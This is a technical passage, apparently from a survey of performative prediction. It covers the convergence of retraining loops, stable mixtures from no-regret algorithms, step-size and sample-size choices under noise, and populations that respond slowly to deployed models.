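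Some problems have no stable model, such as the car park where all drivers switch at a forecast of 0.5. In others, a stable model exists but is PPAD-hard to find. A stable mixture of models avoids both difficulties. Farina and Perdomo showed in February 2026 that an operator can build such a mixture from the models that a standard kind of learning algorithm deploys, no matter how the population responds.

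The proof uses regret, the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, even if an adversary chooses each data point after seeing the current model. This guarantee also covers a population that reacts to the model, because the adversary could choose the same data.

Suppose the operator deploys θ(1) to θ(T) and draws one data point from D(θ(t)) in each round. Compare these models with any fixed model θ′. On the recorded data, the deployed models' average loss exceeds that of θ′ by at most the regret divided by T. What matters for stability is the expected excess,

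(1/T) Σ E[ℓ(z; θ(t)) − ℓ(z; θ′)], where z ~ D(θ(t)).

In each round, the recorded excess differs from the expected excess only by chance. The algorithm fixed θ(t) before the data point arrived, so this difference has mean zero whatever happened earlier, and it drops out in expectation. Therefore, if the operator picks one of the T models uniformly at random, no single model can beat that mixture, on the data the mixture induces, by more than the regret divided by T. This bound holds for any distribution map.

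Refitting on all past data is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. If the slope of the loss is never larger than G, the mixture is stable to within

(G²/2γ) × (ln T + 1)/T.

For a forecast between 0 and 1 with loss ½(z − θ)², G and γ are both 1, and reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 340 deployments. Online gradient descent has a guarantee even when the loss is convex but not strongly convex, though the gap then shrinks only like 1/√T.

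In the car park, refitting on all past data from a first forecast of 0 gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.57. The car park is full in odd rounds and empty in even ones, so the best single forecast for the combined data is about 0.5, and the mixture's loss approaches that forecast's loss. But no individual model is stable. The forecasts approach 0.5 while the car park keeps alternating between full and empty. The mixture can therefore be stable even though the last model hasn't settled, and an operator who deploys only the last model loses the guarantee.

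Farina and Perdomo argue that their result explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback, but this is true only in a narrow sense. The theorem requires a limited range of parameters, and a self-reinforcing loop can become stable by reaching the end of that range. For example, if the bank with a = 1.2 retrains until it predicts that everyone will default, and everyone does, its model is stable.

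The result is more useful when several operators influence the same people. Earlier guarantees required the square root of the sum of the operators' squared feedback ratios to be below 1. Ten navigation services with a ratio of 0.4 each would fail this condition, because their combined value is 1.26. Farina and Perdomo prove that if each service runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data, the services' joint history forms a stable mixture, however many services there are. To use this mixture, the services would have to draw the same past round together, because the mixture depends on which models ran at the same time.

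### Finding a mixture with fewer deployments

Hundreds of deployments are too many for a platform that manages a few dozen a year. In September 2026 Farina and Perdomo published a method that needs only about d log(1/accuracy) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. It starts with the whole range of allowed models and deploys one near the middle. It uses the gradient of the loss on the resulting data to find the direction in which the loss falls, and discards the models on the other side. It then repeats these steps on the remaining range, removing a good part of it each time.

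Eventually the remaining region is so small that every alternative model is at most slightly better than at least one deployed model on the data that deployed model produced. The minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees a single set of weights on the deployed models for which every alternative is at most slightly better on average. The operator can compute these weights from the recorded gradients without further deployments.

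In the car park example, this method is bisection. A forecast of 0.5 fills the car park, so the method discards everything below 0.5. Forecasts of 0.75, 0.625 and so on leave it empty, so the method discards everything above them. The tenth forecast deployed is 0.501. Choosing between 0.5 and 0.501 with nearly equal probability gives a mixture that is stable to within 0.00024. Refitting on all past data would need about 23,000 deployments to guarantee the same accuracy.

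When ρ is at most 1, the operator can replace the mixture with a single model whose parameters are the weighted average of those in the mixture. Farina and Perdomo prove that this model is as close to stable as the mixture, measured by loss. Averaging can fail because the average model induces different data from the models that went into it, but at ρ ≤ 1 the curvature of the loss outweighs that difference. The number of deployments doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1, although it can with full retraining. In the car park, the response jumps, so the condition fails, and the average forecast of about 0.5005 leaves the car park empty.

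The method suits small models best. Ignoring constants, it needs about 70 deployments to reach an accuracy of 0.001 with ten parameters, but millions with a million parameters. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the accuracy is finer than 1/d, where d is the number of parameters. For a large model and a rough accuracy, gradient descent may need fewer deployments, since its guarantee doesn't depend directly on d. The loss must also be convex in the parameters, which excludes most neural networks.

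The method also has practical drawbacks. The early deployments come from the middle of the allowed range and may be much worse than the current model, which a hospital could hardly accept. The method never returns to a region it has discarded, so it can miss the answer if outside conditions change halfway through. A bank that randomises would sometimes treat two identical applicants differently.

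The table compares the options. The conditions on a refer to the one-number example with exact data, before any sampling noise.

| Update rule | When it settles | Deployments needed | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | a between −1 and 1 | Few, unless a is near −1 or 1 | Stable point |
| Partial updates | a below 1, with η below 2/(1 − a) | Few if η suits a | Stable point |
| Penalty δ | Any a, if δ is large enough | Few, unless a/(1 + δ) is near −1 or 1 | Moved, but recoverable if a is known and not 1 |
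| Last two datasets | a between −2 and 1 | Fewer or more, depending on a | Stable point |
| No-regret mixture | Any response, if the loss is convex and the range limited | Hundreds for an accuracy of 0.01 | Stable mixture |
| Cutting away regions | Any response, if the loss is convex and the range limited | About d log(1/accuracy) | Stable mixture, or one model if ρ is at most 1 |

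## Setting step sizes and sample sizes when data are noisy

For the update rules so far, we mostly assumed that the operator sees the exact mean outcome after each deployment. In practice the operator sees a sample, so refitting at the stable point gives a slightly different model each time. How far these models are from the stable point depends on the size of each update and the number of observations used for it.

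### Updating on one observation at a time

Stochastic approximation finds a fixed point through many small updates, each made from noisy data. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced it in 1951. In a retraining loop, the operator deploys θ(t), observes one data point z(t) from D(θ(t)), and moves the model a short way down the slope of the loss at that point:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t)∇ℓ(z(t); θ(t)).

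In the one-number example the slope is θ − z, so the rule becomes

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(t)[z(t) − θ(t)].

If the forecast is 2 minutes, the next driver loses 5 minutes, and η is 0.1, the new forecast is 2.3. This is the partial update from the previous section, with a single outcome in place of the mean.

When the steps are tiny, the model barely moves over a hundred of them, and most of the random errors cancel. The model then follows the average slope. If s is the sum of the step sizes so far, its path stays close to the solution of the differential equation

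dθ/ds = −E[∇ℓ(z; θ)], where z ~ D(θ).

In the one-number example, the right-hand side is μ − (1 − a)θ, and the distance from the stable point is proportional to e^(−(1−a)s). Small steps therefore converge when a is below 1 and diverge when a is above 1, as partial updates do without noise. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that for any ρ of 1 or more, there are problems where gradient steps fail to reach a stable point, whatever the step sizes.

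The steps have to shrink if the noise is to die out, but not too fast. The usual conditions are

Σ η(t) = ∞ and Σ η(t)² < ∞.

The first condition ensures that the steps are large enough in total for the model to reach the stable point from anywhere. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on violate it, and at a = 0.5 they never remove the last 29% of the initial error. The second condition limits the noise, because each step adds variance proportional to η². Steps proportional to 1/t meet both conditions. A constant step meets only the first, so the model gets close to the stable point but keeps fluctuating around it.

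### Proving convergence with a Lyapunov function

The differential equation describes only the average motion. To show that noise can't carry the model away, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the squared distance to the stable point as a Lyapunov function. Write e for θ(t) − θ_S. Expanding the square gives

‖θ(t+1) − θ_S‖² = ‖e‖² − 2η∇ℓ(z; θ(t))·e + η²‖∇ℓ(z; θ(t))‖².

(If the operator moves the model back into a convex allowed range after a step, the distance can only get smaller.)

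The middle term has to pull the model inwards on average. Let g(θ, φ) be the average slope of the loss at model θ on the data that model φ induces. The average of the middle product is g(θ, θ)·e, with θ = θ(t), and it splits into three parts:

g(θ, θ)·e = [g(θ, θ) − g(θ, θ_S)]·e + [g(θ, θ_S) − g(θ_S, θ_S)]·e + g(θ_S, θ_S)·e.

- The first part compares the same model on two datasets. The datasets differ by at most ε‖e‖ and the slope changes by at most β per unit of data, so this part is at least −εβ‖e‖².
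- The second part compares two models on the same data. Strong convexity makes it at least γ‖e‖².
- The third part is at least 0, because θ_S minimises the loss on its own data.

So the inward pull is at least q‖e‖², where q = γ − εβ is the loss's curvature minus the effect of the feedback. The constant q is positive exactly when ρ is below 1.

The last term contains the noise. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the average squared slope is at most σ² + L²‖θ − G(θ)‖², where G(θ) is the full refit. In the one-number example σ² is the variance of the outcomes and L is 1. The distance from θ to G(θ) is at most (1 + ρ)‖e‖, which is less than 2‖e‖. With V(t) for the expected squared distance, everything together gives

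V(t+1) ≤ (1 − 2ηq + 4η²L²)V(t) + η²σ².

For a constant step of at most q/(4L²), the bracket is at most 1 − ηq, and repeating the inequality gives

V(t) ≤ (1 − ηq)ᵗV(0) + ησ²/q.

The first term goes to zero, leaving the second as an error floor. Halving the step size halves the floor but roughly doubles the time needed to reach it.

Decreasing steps remove the floor. Take η(t) = 1/(q(t + k)) with k = 8L²/q², and let M be the larger of 2σ² and 8L²V(0). Then

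V(t) ≤ M/(q²(t + k)).

The proof is by induction. At t = 0 the bound holds by the choice of M. Suppose it holds at t, and write n for t + k. Since n is at least k, the term 4η²L² is at most 1/(2n), and σ² is at most M/2. The recursion then gives

V(t+1) ≤ (M/q²) × [(1 − 1.5/n)/n + 0.5/n²] = (M/q²) × (n − 1)/n².

This is below M/(q²(n + 1)), because (n − 1)(n + 1) is less than n². The squared error therefore falls like 1/t, the same rate as without feedback. But feedback reduces q, which makes the bound larger. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, q is 0.1, and reducing the noise part of the bound to a given size takes 100 times as many samples as it would without feedback.

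### How much noise remains in the one-number example

Here the long-run error needs no inequality. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − η(1 − a) and adds noise of variance η²σ². The variance settles where the two effects balance:

V = ησ²/[(1 − a)(2 − η(1 − a))].

The table uses σ² = 1.

| a | Long-run squared error, η = 0.1 | Samples to cut the initial error tenfold | Long-run squared error, η = 0.01 | Samples to cut the initial error tenfold |
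|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 230 | 0.050 | 2,302 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 45 | 0.010 | 460 |
| 0 | 0.053 | 22 | 0.0050 | 230 |
| −0.5 | 0.036 | 15 | 0.0034 | 153 |
| −2 | 0.020 | 7 | 0.0017 | 76 |

When feedback is self-negating, a forecast that is too high by chance lowers the next outcomes, so retraining corrects the error sooner than under self-reinforcing feedback, which raises them. The general bound ησ²/q doesn't capture this difference. It gives 0.2 for both a = 0.5 and a = −0.5, because ε measures the strength of the feedback but not its direction.

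The best decreasing step size is η(t) = 1/[(1 − a)(t + 1)], starting from t = 0. The squared error after t samples is then σ²/[(1 − a)²t], which is 4σ²/t at a = 0.5 and 0.44σ²/t at a = −0.5.

An operator who ignores feedback would probably use η(t) = 1/(t + 1), which weights all past data equally. This is a poor choice at a = 0.9, because the squared error falls only like t^(−0.2), so cutting it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many samples.

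The operator can avoid this without knowing a by taking larger steps, proportional to 1/t^ν with ν between 1/2 and 1, and using the average of all the models deployed so far as the estimate of the stable point. Averaging smooths out the noise in the individual models. Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2022), in *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, prove that when ρ is below 1 this average reaches the same σ²/[(1 − a)²t] for large t.

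All of this assumes that the stable point stays where it is. If outside conditions keep changing, decreasing steps eventually become too small to follow them, and a constant step is better. Suppose μ rises by v with every sample. The model then lags behind the stable point by v/[η(1 − a)²], while the noise adds a variance of about ησ²/[2(1 − a)]. The total squared error is smallest near

η = (2v/σ)^(2/3)/(1 − a).

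For v = 0.001 and σ = 1, this is about 0.032 at a = 0.5 and 0.011 at a = −0.5. For gradient steps in general, Lee and Zrnic prove error bounds that grow with the total distance the target moves, called the path length.

### Deploying after every sample or after many

Few organisations can release a new model after every observation. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare this approach, called greedy deployment, with lazy deployment, which makes many updates on data from the same deployed model before releasing the result. With enough samples per round, lazy deployment comes close to full retraining.

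Greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ samples, and equally many deployments, to bring the expected squared error down to δ. Lazy deployment with samples collected in proportion to k^α in round k needs about 1/δ^(1/α) deployments and slightly more than 1/δ^(1+1/α) samples. For δ = 0.01 and α = 2, ignoring constants, lazy deployment needs 10 deployments and 1,000 samples, while greedy deployment needs 100 of each.

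The number of samples needed depends on the constants and on how the batches grow. Suppose a = 0.5, μ = 3 and σ² = 1, the first model is θ = 3, and the bank wants a squared error of at most 0.01 around the stable point of 6. Greedy deployment with the best step sizes takes 400 samples and 400 deployments. Seven full refits on 142 samples each take 994 samples, but most of the early data are wasted because each later refit halves the errors left by earlier ones. If the bank instead roughly doubles the batch each round, using 4, 7, 14, 28, 55, 110 and 220 samples, it reaches the target in seven rounds with 438 samples. Greedy deployment uses 38 fewer samples than this but requires 393 more deployments, so it is cheaper only if a deployment costs less than a tenth as much as a sample.

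With a = −0.5, the stable point is 2 and greedy deployment needs 45 samples. Doubling the batch size each round takes about 400 samples over six rounds, because the last refit doesn't benefit from the self-correction that frequent deployment allows. Greedy deployment is therefore preferable here as long as one deployment takes less effort than collecting about nine samples.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found in simulations that greedy deployment did better under weak feedback and lazy deployment under strong feedback. One of their test cases is the one-number example with μ = 10, σ = 0.1 and a first model of 10. Their step sizes, with k samples in round k of lazy deployment, give these root-mean-square errors after about 50,000 samples:

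| a | Initial error | Greedy deployment | Lazy deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.0008 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 1.4 | 0.013 |

Much of the gap at a = 0.9 comes from the step sizes, not the deployment schedule. The theorem's formula starts greedy deployment with a step of about 1/80, which is far too small. A constant step of 0.1 would reduce its error to 0.07. Step sizes don't explain all of lazy deployment's advantage, however. In the credit-scoring simulation at ε = 100, far outside the theorem's range, lazy deployment did much better even though both methods started with the same step.

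Those tests of the one-number example all used self-reinforcing feedback. The advice reverses when feedback is strongly self-negating. At a = −2, greedy deployment with small steps converges quickly, while lazy deployment with large batches diverges because it approaches full retraining. An operator who must use large batches then needs partial updates.

When samples are very small, an operator might want to guard against their errors. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, refit against the worst distribution near the observed sample, with a penalty for distance from it. They prove that the models converge to a robust version of the stable point, or to a neighbourhood of it if the operator finds the worst case only approximately. However, they assume that the observed sample varies smoothly with the model. Fresh samples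 don't, since deploying the same model twice gives two different samples. The method also makes no difference in the one-number example if outcomes are unbounded, because it multiplies the squared loss by a constant, so the refit is still the sample mean.

### Putting a confidence interval around the stable point

For greedy deployment, Cutler and colleagues prove that the average of the first t models is approximately normal around the stable point, with covariance

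W⁻¹ΣW⁻ᵀ/t.

Σ is the covariance of the loss's slope at the stable point. W describes how the average slope changes with the model, and it has two parts: the change on fixed data, and the change that comes from the data's response. In the one-number example these are 1 and −a, so a 95% interval is

average ± 1.96σ/[(1 − a)√t].

With σ = 2 minutes and 400 trips, the margin is 0.39 minutes at a = 0.5 and 0.13 at a = −0.5. An analyst who ignores feedback would calculate 0.20 in both cases. At a = 0.5, the analyst's nominal 95% interval contains the stable point about 67% of the time.

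When a model has several parameters, the estimates can be much more uncertain in one direction than in another. In an example by Cutler and colleagues, each of two outcomes has a mean of 0.9 times the prediction for the other. An error shared by both predictions reinforces itself, while an error in the difference between them corrects itself. As a result, the standard error is 19 times as large for the shared direction as for the difference.

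Cutler and colleagues also prove that no other method can do better in large samples without stronger assumptions about the population, even one that estimates how the data respond to deployment. The result requires the stable point to lie inside the allowed range, not on its edge. It concerns only the number of samples, and they acknowledge that deployment has other drawbacks, including the wait for people to adapt (the subject of the next section).

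Most operators refit on batches instead, and for them the February 2026 framework by Zhang and colleagues fits better. If every round has N samples, the covariance of the model in round t is approximately C(t)/N, where

C(t) = S(t) + J C(t−1) Jᵀ.

S(t) is the sampling error of the latest refit, and J, the derivative of the refit with respect to the deployed model, determines how much of the earlier error carries over. In the one-number example, J is a, and C(t) approaches σ²/(1 − a²). With 400 trips per round and σ = 2, the standard error is 0.1 minutes for a single refit and rises to 0.115 minutes in the long run if a is 0.5 or −0.5.

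J depends on how the population responds, which cannot be estimated from a single dataset. Zhang and colleagues estimate J by fitting a parametric model of the distribution map, but the estimated covariance is correct in large samples only if that parametric model includes the true response. A randomised comparison of two deployed models avoids this assumption when there are only a few parameters.

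This interval has a different centre from the one an operator wants. It covers the model that noiseless retraining would have reached in round t, which may still be far from the stable point. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) corrects for this by widening the region by the largest distance that could remain,

ρᵗ‖θ(0) − θ_S‖.

If forecasts lie between 0 and 5 minutes and ρ is 0.5, the remaining distance is at most 0.16 minutes after five rounds and 0.005 after ten. Adding the sampling margin of 0.23 gives total margins of 0.38 and 0.23 minutes. The sampling margin shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. In the earlier guarantee by Perdomo and colleagues, it shrank as n^(−1/m), where m is the dimension of the data, so halving it in ten dimensions took about 1,000 times as many.

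The weak point is ρ, which an operator may well underestimate because field measurements give only a lower bound on ε. If ρ is really 0.9, the distance remaining after ten rounds could be 1.7 minutes instead of 0.005, and the interval would be far too narrow.

### When the loss is not convex

The Lyapunov proof above uses the distance to a unique stable point, but a neural network may have many stable points or none, and a full refit may have several equally good solutions. The average gradient on the data that a model induces is generally not the gradient of any single function, so the operator can't simply treat the process as gradient descent on a fixed function.

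Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, use a Lyapunov function that changes with every deployment. Let J(θ; φ) be the average loss of model θ on the data that φ induces. In round t they track J(θ; θ(t)), the loss on the current data. A small step lowers it on average by at least

(η/2)‖∇J‖² − (L/2)η²σ²,

where ∇J is the average slope at the current model on its own data, σ² bounds the variance of individual slopes, and L now stands for the smoothness of the loss in the parameters. Deploying the new model then changes the data, which can raise the loss by at most L_z ε times the length of the step. (L_z is again the most the loss can change per unit change in the data.) The gain from descent and the loss from feedback are both proportional to η, so shrinking the steps doesn't make the feedback term disappear.

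Adding up these changes over T rounds with η = 1/√T, for T large enough, gives a bound on the average of ‖∇J‖²:

4(Δ + Lσ²/2)/√T + 4L_z ε(σ + L_z ε).

Δ is the initial loss minus a lower bound on the loss. The first term vanishes as T grows, and the second is a permanent bias.

As with the neural network trained by gradient steps on credit data, this end state is weaker than stability under full retraining. The loss is only nearly flat around a typical model on the data that model induces. The guarantee also applies to a model drawn at random from the T deployed ones, not to the last. However, it has no threshold for ε, because Li and Wai require the loss to change at a limited rate with the data. Alternatively, they allow a bounded loss if the total variation distance between datasets, the largest difference in the probability of any event, grows at most in proportion to the change in the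 model. Strong feedback then makes the bound larger but not invalid, though a large enough bound is useless.

When ε is small, the bias is roughly proportional to σε, so noisy gradients make the feedback problem worse. Larger batches reduce this term. With exact gradients, only a term in ε² remains, and lazy deployment gets close to the same result. For L_z ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the bias is at most 0.040 under greedy deployment, 0.013 with 100 updates between deployments, and 0.0016 as the number of updates between deployments goes to infinity.

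Some bias of order ε² is probably unavoidable. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, θ, inside a circle of radius 1, the loss is −z·θ, and the mean of z is ε times θ turned by 90 degrees. Small steps then move the model around the circle forever. The slope of the loss always has length ε, so the squared slope stays at ε².

Li and Wai's experiments only partly support the theory. With a linear classifier on artificial data, the squared slope levelled off at a value that rose with ε, but they used a fixed step size, which leaves some noise even without bias. With a small neural network that filtered spam, the result hardly depended on ε, they suspect because of how they simulated the spammers' response.

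*SPRINT-SVRG* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes the part of the bias that depends on noise. The method periodically measures the slope over the entire population at a snapshot model θ′. Between snapshots, it observes one person at a time, calculates that person's slope at both the current model and θ′, and adds the difference to the population slope. Noise common to both calculations cancels. Using a Lyapunov function that adds a multiple of ‖θ − θ′‖² to the current model's loss on its own data, they prove that the average squared slope falls like 1/T, instead of 1/√T, to a level of order ε² + ε⁴ that doesn't depend on the noise. In their tests on credit and image data, the method converged faster and more steadily than greedy deployment.

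Because of the snapshots, the method needs more than n/δ slope calculations, ignoring constants, to reach an accuracy of δ on a population of n people. Greedy deployment needs about 1/δ², so the method loses its advantage when the population is very large and the required accuracy is modest. If nobody can observe the whole population, the proof again needs an assumption about the noise.

In the one-number example, the cancellation is complete, and each step moves the model towards the mean outcome under the snapshot. A long gap between snapshots therefore amounts to full retraining and brings back the oscillation that small steps avoid. At a = −1.2 and η = 0.1, the models converge with up to 22 steps between snapshots and diverge with 23.

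## Setting the pace of retraining when people respond slowly

The results so far mostly assume that the data follow D(θ) as soon as the operator deploys θ. But a loan applicant may need months to build up the credit history that a new scoring rule rewards. When people respond this slowly, the operator also has to decide how long to leave each model in place.

### A population with a memory

Tr(θ, Q) is again the distribution that follows Q under model θ. The loop comes to rest only when neither the population nor the model moves:

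Q_S = Tr(θ_S, Q_S) and θ_S = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z ~ Q_S.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, call this a stable pair. If the population settles at one distribution D(θ) under each fixed model θ, then θ_S is a stable point in the earlier sense. So a slow response affects whether and how fast retraining reaches the stable point, but not where that point is.

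Kehrenberg and colleagues note that an operator could treat a stateful population as a reinforcement learning problem. They expect methods designed for retraining to be more efficient, because the operator sees a sample of the current population each round.

To find a convergence condition, run the loop from two different starts. Suppose that moving the present distribution by one unit moves the next one by at most ε_Q, and that changing the model by one unit moves it by at most ε_θ. After a refit, the two models differ by at most β/γ times the distance between the two datasets. The next two datasets are therefore closer than the last two by a factor of at least

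ε_Q + ε_θβ/γ,

as long as this number is below 1. Brown and colleagues use a single constant ε for both effects, so their condition is ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

They also show that the condition can't be relaxed in general. Suppose every outcome is 1 + ε(y + θ), where y is the previous outcome, and the loss is squared, so that β = γ. Each refit then replaces the model θ with 1 + 2εθ. At ε = 0.6 the models diverge, even though the population would settle under any fixed model and ε would pass the test for a population without memory (ε below 1). Memory makes a model's effect accumulate, so a one-unit change in the model eventually moves the outcome by 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1.5. In general, the settled response has a sensitivity of up to ε/(1 − ε), and the condition amounts to requiring that the feedback ratio calculated from this sensitivity is below 1.

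A single constant is too strict for slow populations, however. Suppose the population closes a fraction κ of the gap each round:

Tr(θ, Q) = (1 − κ)Q + κD(θ).

At κ = 0.2, the present distribution carries over with a weight of 0.8, so ε is at least 0.8 and the condition fails for squared loss. With separate constants, the factor is 1 − κ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the feedback ratio of D. The factor is below 1 whenever ρ is below 1, so this kind of slowness delays convergence but does not prevent it.

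Farina and Perdomo extend their regret argument to data that can depend in any way on all past models, as listening habits on a music platform might. A no-regret algorithm then deploys a stable sequence of models, meaning that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that arose. But the operator can't reproduce those data later by drawing past models at random, because the order of deployment mattered.

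### Waiting before each refit

When a population responds slowly, the theory gives a reason to wait between refits only if refits take substantial resources. Brown and colleagues analyze delayed retraining, which keeps each model in place until the data nearly stop changing. It takes on the order of log²(1/δ) rounds to come within a distance δ of the stable point, compared with log(1/δ) for retraining every round. Its guarantee is also stricter, because the settled feedback ratio must be below 1/2 to allow for incomplete settling.

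Their credit simulation supports this. They made three copies of the applicant population, one responding to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Refitting every third round needed fewer refits to converge at the two lower feedback strengths, but refitting every round converged in less elapsed time in every setting they tried. Accuracy levelled off long before the models did, except under the strongest feedback, where it rose much more slowly when they waited between refits. Over the first ten rounds, waiting reduced the fastest group's advantage in favourable predictions only from 2.4 to 2.1 percentage points, although the researchers had guessed it would be fairer to the slow groups.

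For self-negating feedback, waiting can prevent convergence. In the one-number example, three such groups make the mean outcome depend on the average of the last three models, so retraining every round has the same effect as training on the last three datasets, and it converges for a between −3 and 1. If the operator waits until all three groups have caught up, the mean outcome depends only on the latest model, and retraining converges only for a between −1 and 1.

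### When both sides move gradually

Suppose a city publishes a forecast θ of the rush-hour delay on a commuter road. Each week it moves the forecast a fraction η of the way to the latest mean delay p, while commuters gradually change their habits:

θ(t+1) = (1 − η)θ(t) + ηp(t)

p(t+1) = (1 − κ)p(t) + κ[μ + aθ(t)].

Both rest at μ/(1 − a). The errors follow a matrix with two eigenvalues, whose product is

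(1 − η)(1 − κ) − aηκ = 1 − η − κ + ηκ(1 − a).

When a is sufficiently negative, the eigenvalues are a complex pair and the errors oscillate. Each eigenvalue then has a size equal to the square root of the product, so the oscillation dies out exactly when the product is below 1. Dividing by ηκ turns this into

1 − a < 1/η + 1/κ.

If a is negative but the eigenvalues are real, the errors always shrink and the inequality holds anyway.

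The right-hand side is the sum of the two response times in weeks. With a = −3 and μ = 40, the stable forecast is 10 minutes and the left-hand side is 4. At η = κ = 0.6, the right-hand side is only 3.33, and the oscillation grows by about 11% a week. Lowering either η or κ to 0.2 raises the right-hand side to 6.67, and the oscillation shrinks by about 18% a week. The table starts with a forecast of 11 minutes and a delay of 10 minutes.

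| Week | Forecast, η = κ = 0.6 | Forecast, η = 0.2, κ = 0.6 | Forecast, η = 0.6, κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| 1 | 10.40 | 10.80 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 9.08 | 10.28 | 9.80 |
| 3 | 8.77 | 9.79 | 9.49 |
| 4 | 10.16 | 9.56 | 9.52 |
| 5 | 11.65 | 9.61 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 11.13 | 9.84 | 10.05 |
| 7 | 8.85 | 10.07 | 10.22 |
| 8 | 7.68 | 10.19 | 10.23 |

The inequality rules out growing oscillations but still allows ones that don't grow. To avoid any overshoot at κ = 0.6, the city would need η below about 0.04.

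The loop converges at any pair of speeds up to 1 if a is between 0 and 1, and diverges at any such pair if a is above 1. As with partial updates, changing the pace can make a diverging loop converge only if the feedback is self-negating.

### Treating the faster side as settled

Two-timescale analysis replaces two coupled equations by one. If η is much smaller than κ, the forecast hardly moves while commuters adjust, so p stays close to μ + aθ. Substituting this into the first equation gives

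θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η[μ − (1 − a)θ(t)].

This is the partial update for a population without memory, and for small η it converges at any a below 1. If κ is much smaller than η, the forecast adjusts faster than the commuters do, so θ stays close to p. The delay then follows the same equation with κ in place of η. An operator whose steps shrink over time eventually adjusts more slowly than the commuters, even without planning to.

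In the commuter example, the forecast and the commuters' response don't have to move at different speeds, since making both slow would also work. But equal speeds can fail when the response has several stages. Suppose commuters first look into other routes and only later change their routine, which adds a third variable between forecast and delay. If all three variables move at the same small speed, the oscillation grows whenever a is below −8, no matter how small that speed is. A forecast that moves much more slowly than the commuters would still converge.

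Both directions lead to the same point here because commuters react only to the forecast they see. People who expect the model to react may behave differently. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues cite ride-share drivers who log off together to trigger surge pricing and then log back on (*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, 2021). They prove that when the operator updates much faster than the population, the population can in effect choose which model it will face.

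In their regression example, applicants can raise a feature by up to B units without changing their true outcome. Suppose B is 2 and the outcome equals the original feature, which has mean 0 and variance 1, plus noise. If the bank keeps the same model for a long time, applicants raise the feature by the full 2 units. The bank's best slope is then 0.2, which adds 0.4 points to each applicant's score. If the bank instead refits before applicants can change the feature again, raising it by m lowers the slope to 1/(1 + m²), so the gain m/(1 + m²) is largest at m = 1. Applicants then gain 0.5 points, and the bank's loss, excluding noise, falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

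Both sides do better with fast retraining, but the example depends on the model having no constant term. If it had one, the bank could use it to subtract a shift that everyone makes. Zrnic and colleagues also consider logistic regression where only applicants with the unfavourable outcome can shift, and prove that neither side loses when the population leads.

The slow operator tries small variations of the model to find the performative optimum, rather than only refitting, and keeps each variation deployed while people adjust. If people improve their response by gradient steps on a suitably curved objective, a fixed number of steps per model is enough, because people start each period from where the last one ended.

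### A Lyapunov function for two errors

When the population has a memory, the model's distance from the stable point can't serve as a Lyapunov function on its own, because it can grow from one week to the next. In the table's middle column, the forecast is 0.07 minutes from the stable point in week 7 and 0.19 minutes in week 8. The Lyapunov function also has to include how far the population is from settling.

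Take the model as the slower side. Let e be its error, θ − θ_S, and let f be the population's gap, p − (μ + aθ). Then

e(t+1) = [1 − η(1 − a)]e(t) + ηf(t)

f(t+1) = (1 − κ)f(t) − a[θ(t+1) − θ(t)].

The population closes a fraction κ of its gap each round, but every change of model reopens it. The composite Lyapunov function is V = |e| + b|f|, for some positive weight b. The change of model is η[f − (1 − a)e], so if η(1 − a) is at most 1,

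V(t+1) ≤ [1 − η(1 − a)(1 − b|a|)]|e(t)| + [b(1 − κ) + η(1 + b|a|)]|f(t)|.

V shrinks if the first bracket is below 1 and the second is below b. That requires b|a| < 1 and η(1 + b|a|) < bκ, and a suitable b exists exactly when

η < κ/(2|a|).

The stronger the feedback, the more slowly the model must change relative to the population. For a = −3 and κ = 0.6, the proof requires η below 0.1, while the exact limit is 0.43. The proof's bound is stricter than necessary because absolute values discard the sign of the feedback.

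The same construction works for whole distributions. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) replaces |f| with the Wasserstein distance between the current distribution and the one where the population would settle. It proves that the average squared gradient of the long-run loss falls like 1/√T over T rounds, the same rate as without feedback, and the operator never has to wait. The method aims for the best long-run loss rather than the stable point, so it needs an estimate of how the settled population responds to the model (a in the one-number example). The main theory also assumes that the effect of the population's past fades at a steady rate, which excludes populations that might settle in different states under the same model.

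### Noisy data from a slow population

When people respond slowly, each new observation depends on earlier ones, so gradient steps are biased as well as noisy. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, model the data as a Markov chain where the next observation depends only on the current one and the deployed model. They prove that greedy deployment still converges to the stable point when ρ is below 1. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the expected squared error falls at rate 1/t, as it does for a population without memory.

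The proof adds up how much the population's current state will distort all future gradients. This sum is finite because the state's influence fades over time. Each gradient error then splits into mean-zero noise and a difference between consecutive sums, and these differences largely cancel over many steps. When people respond more slowly, the state's influence takes longer to fade, which makes the constant in the bound larger.

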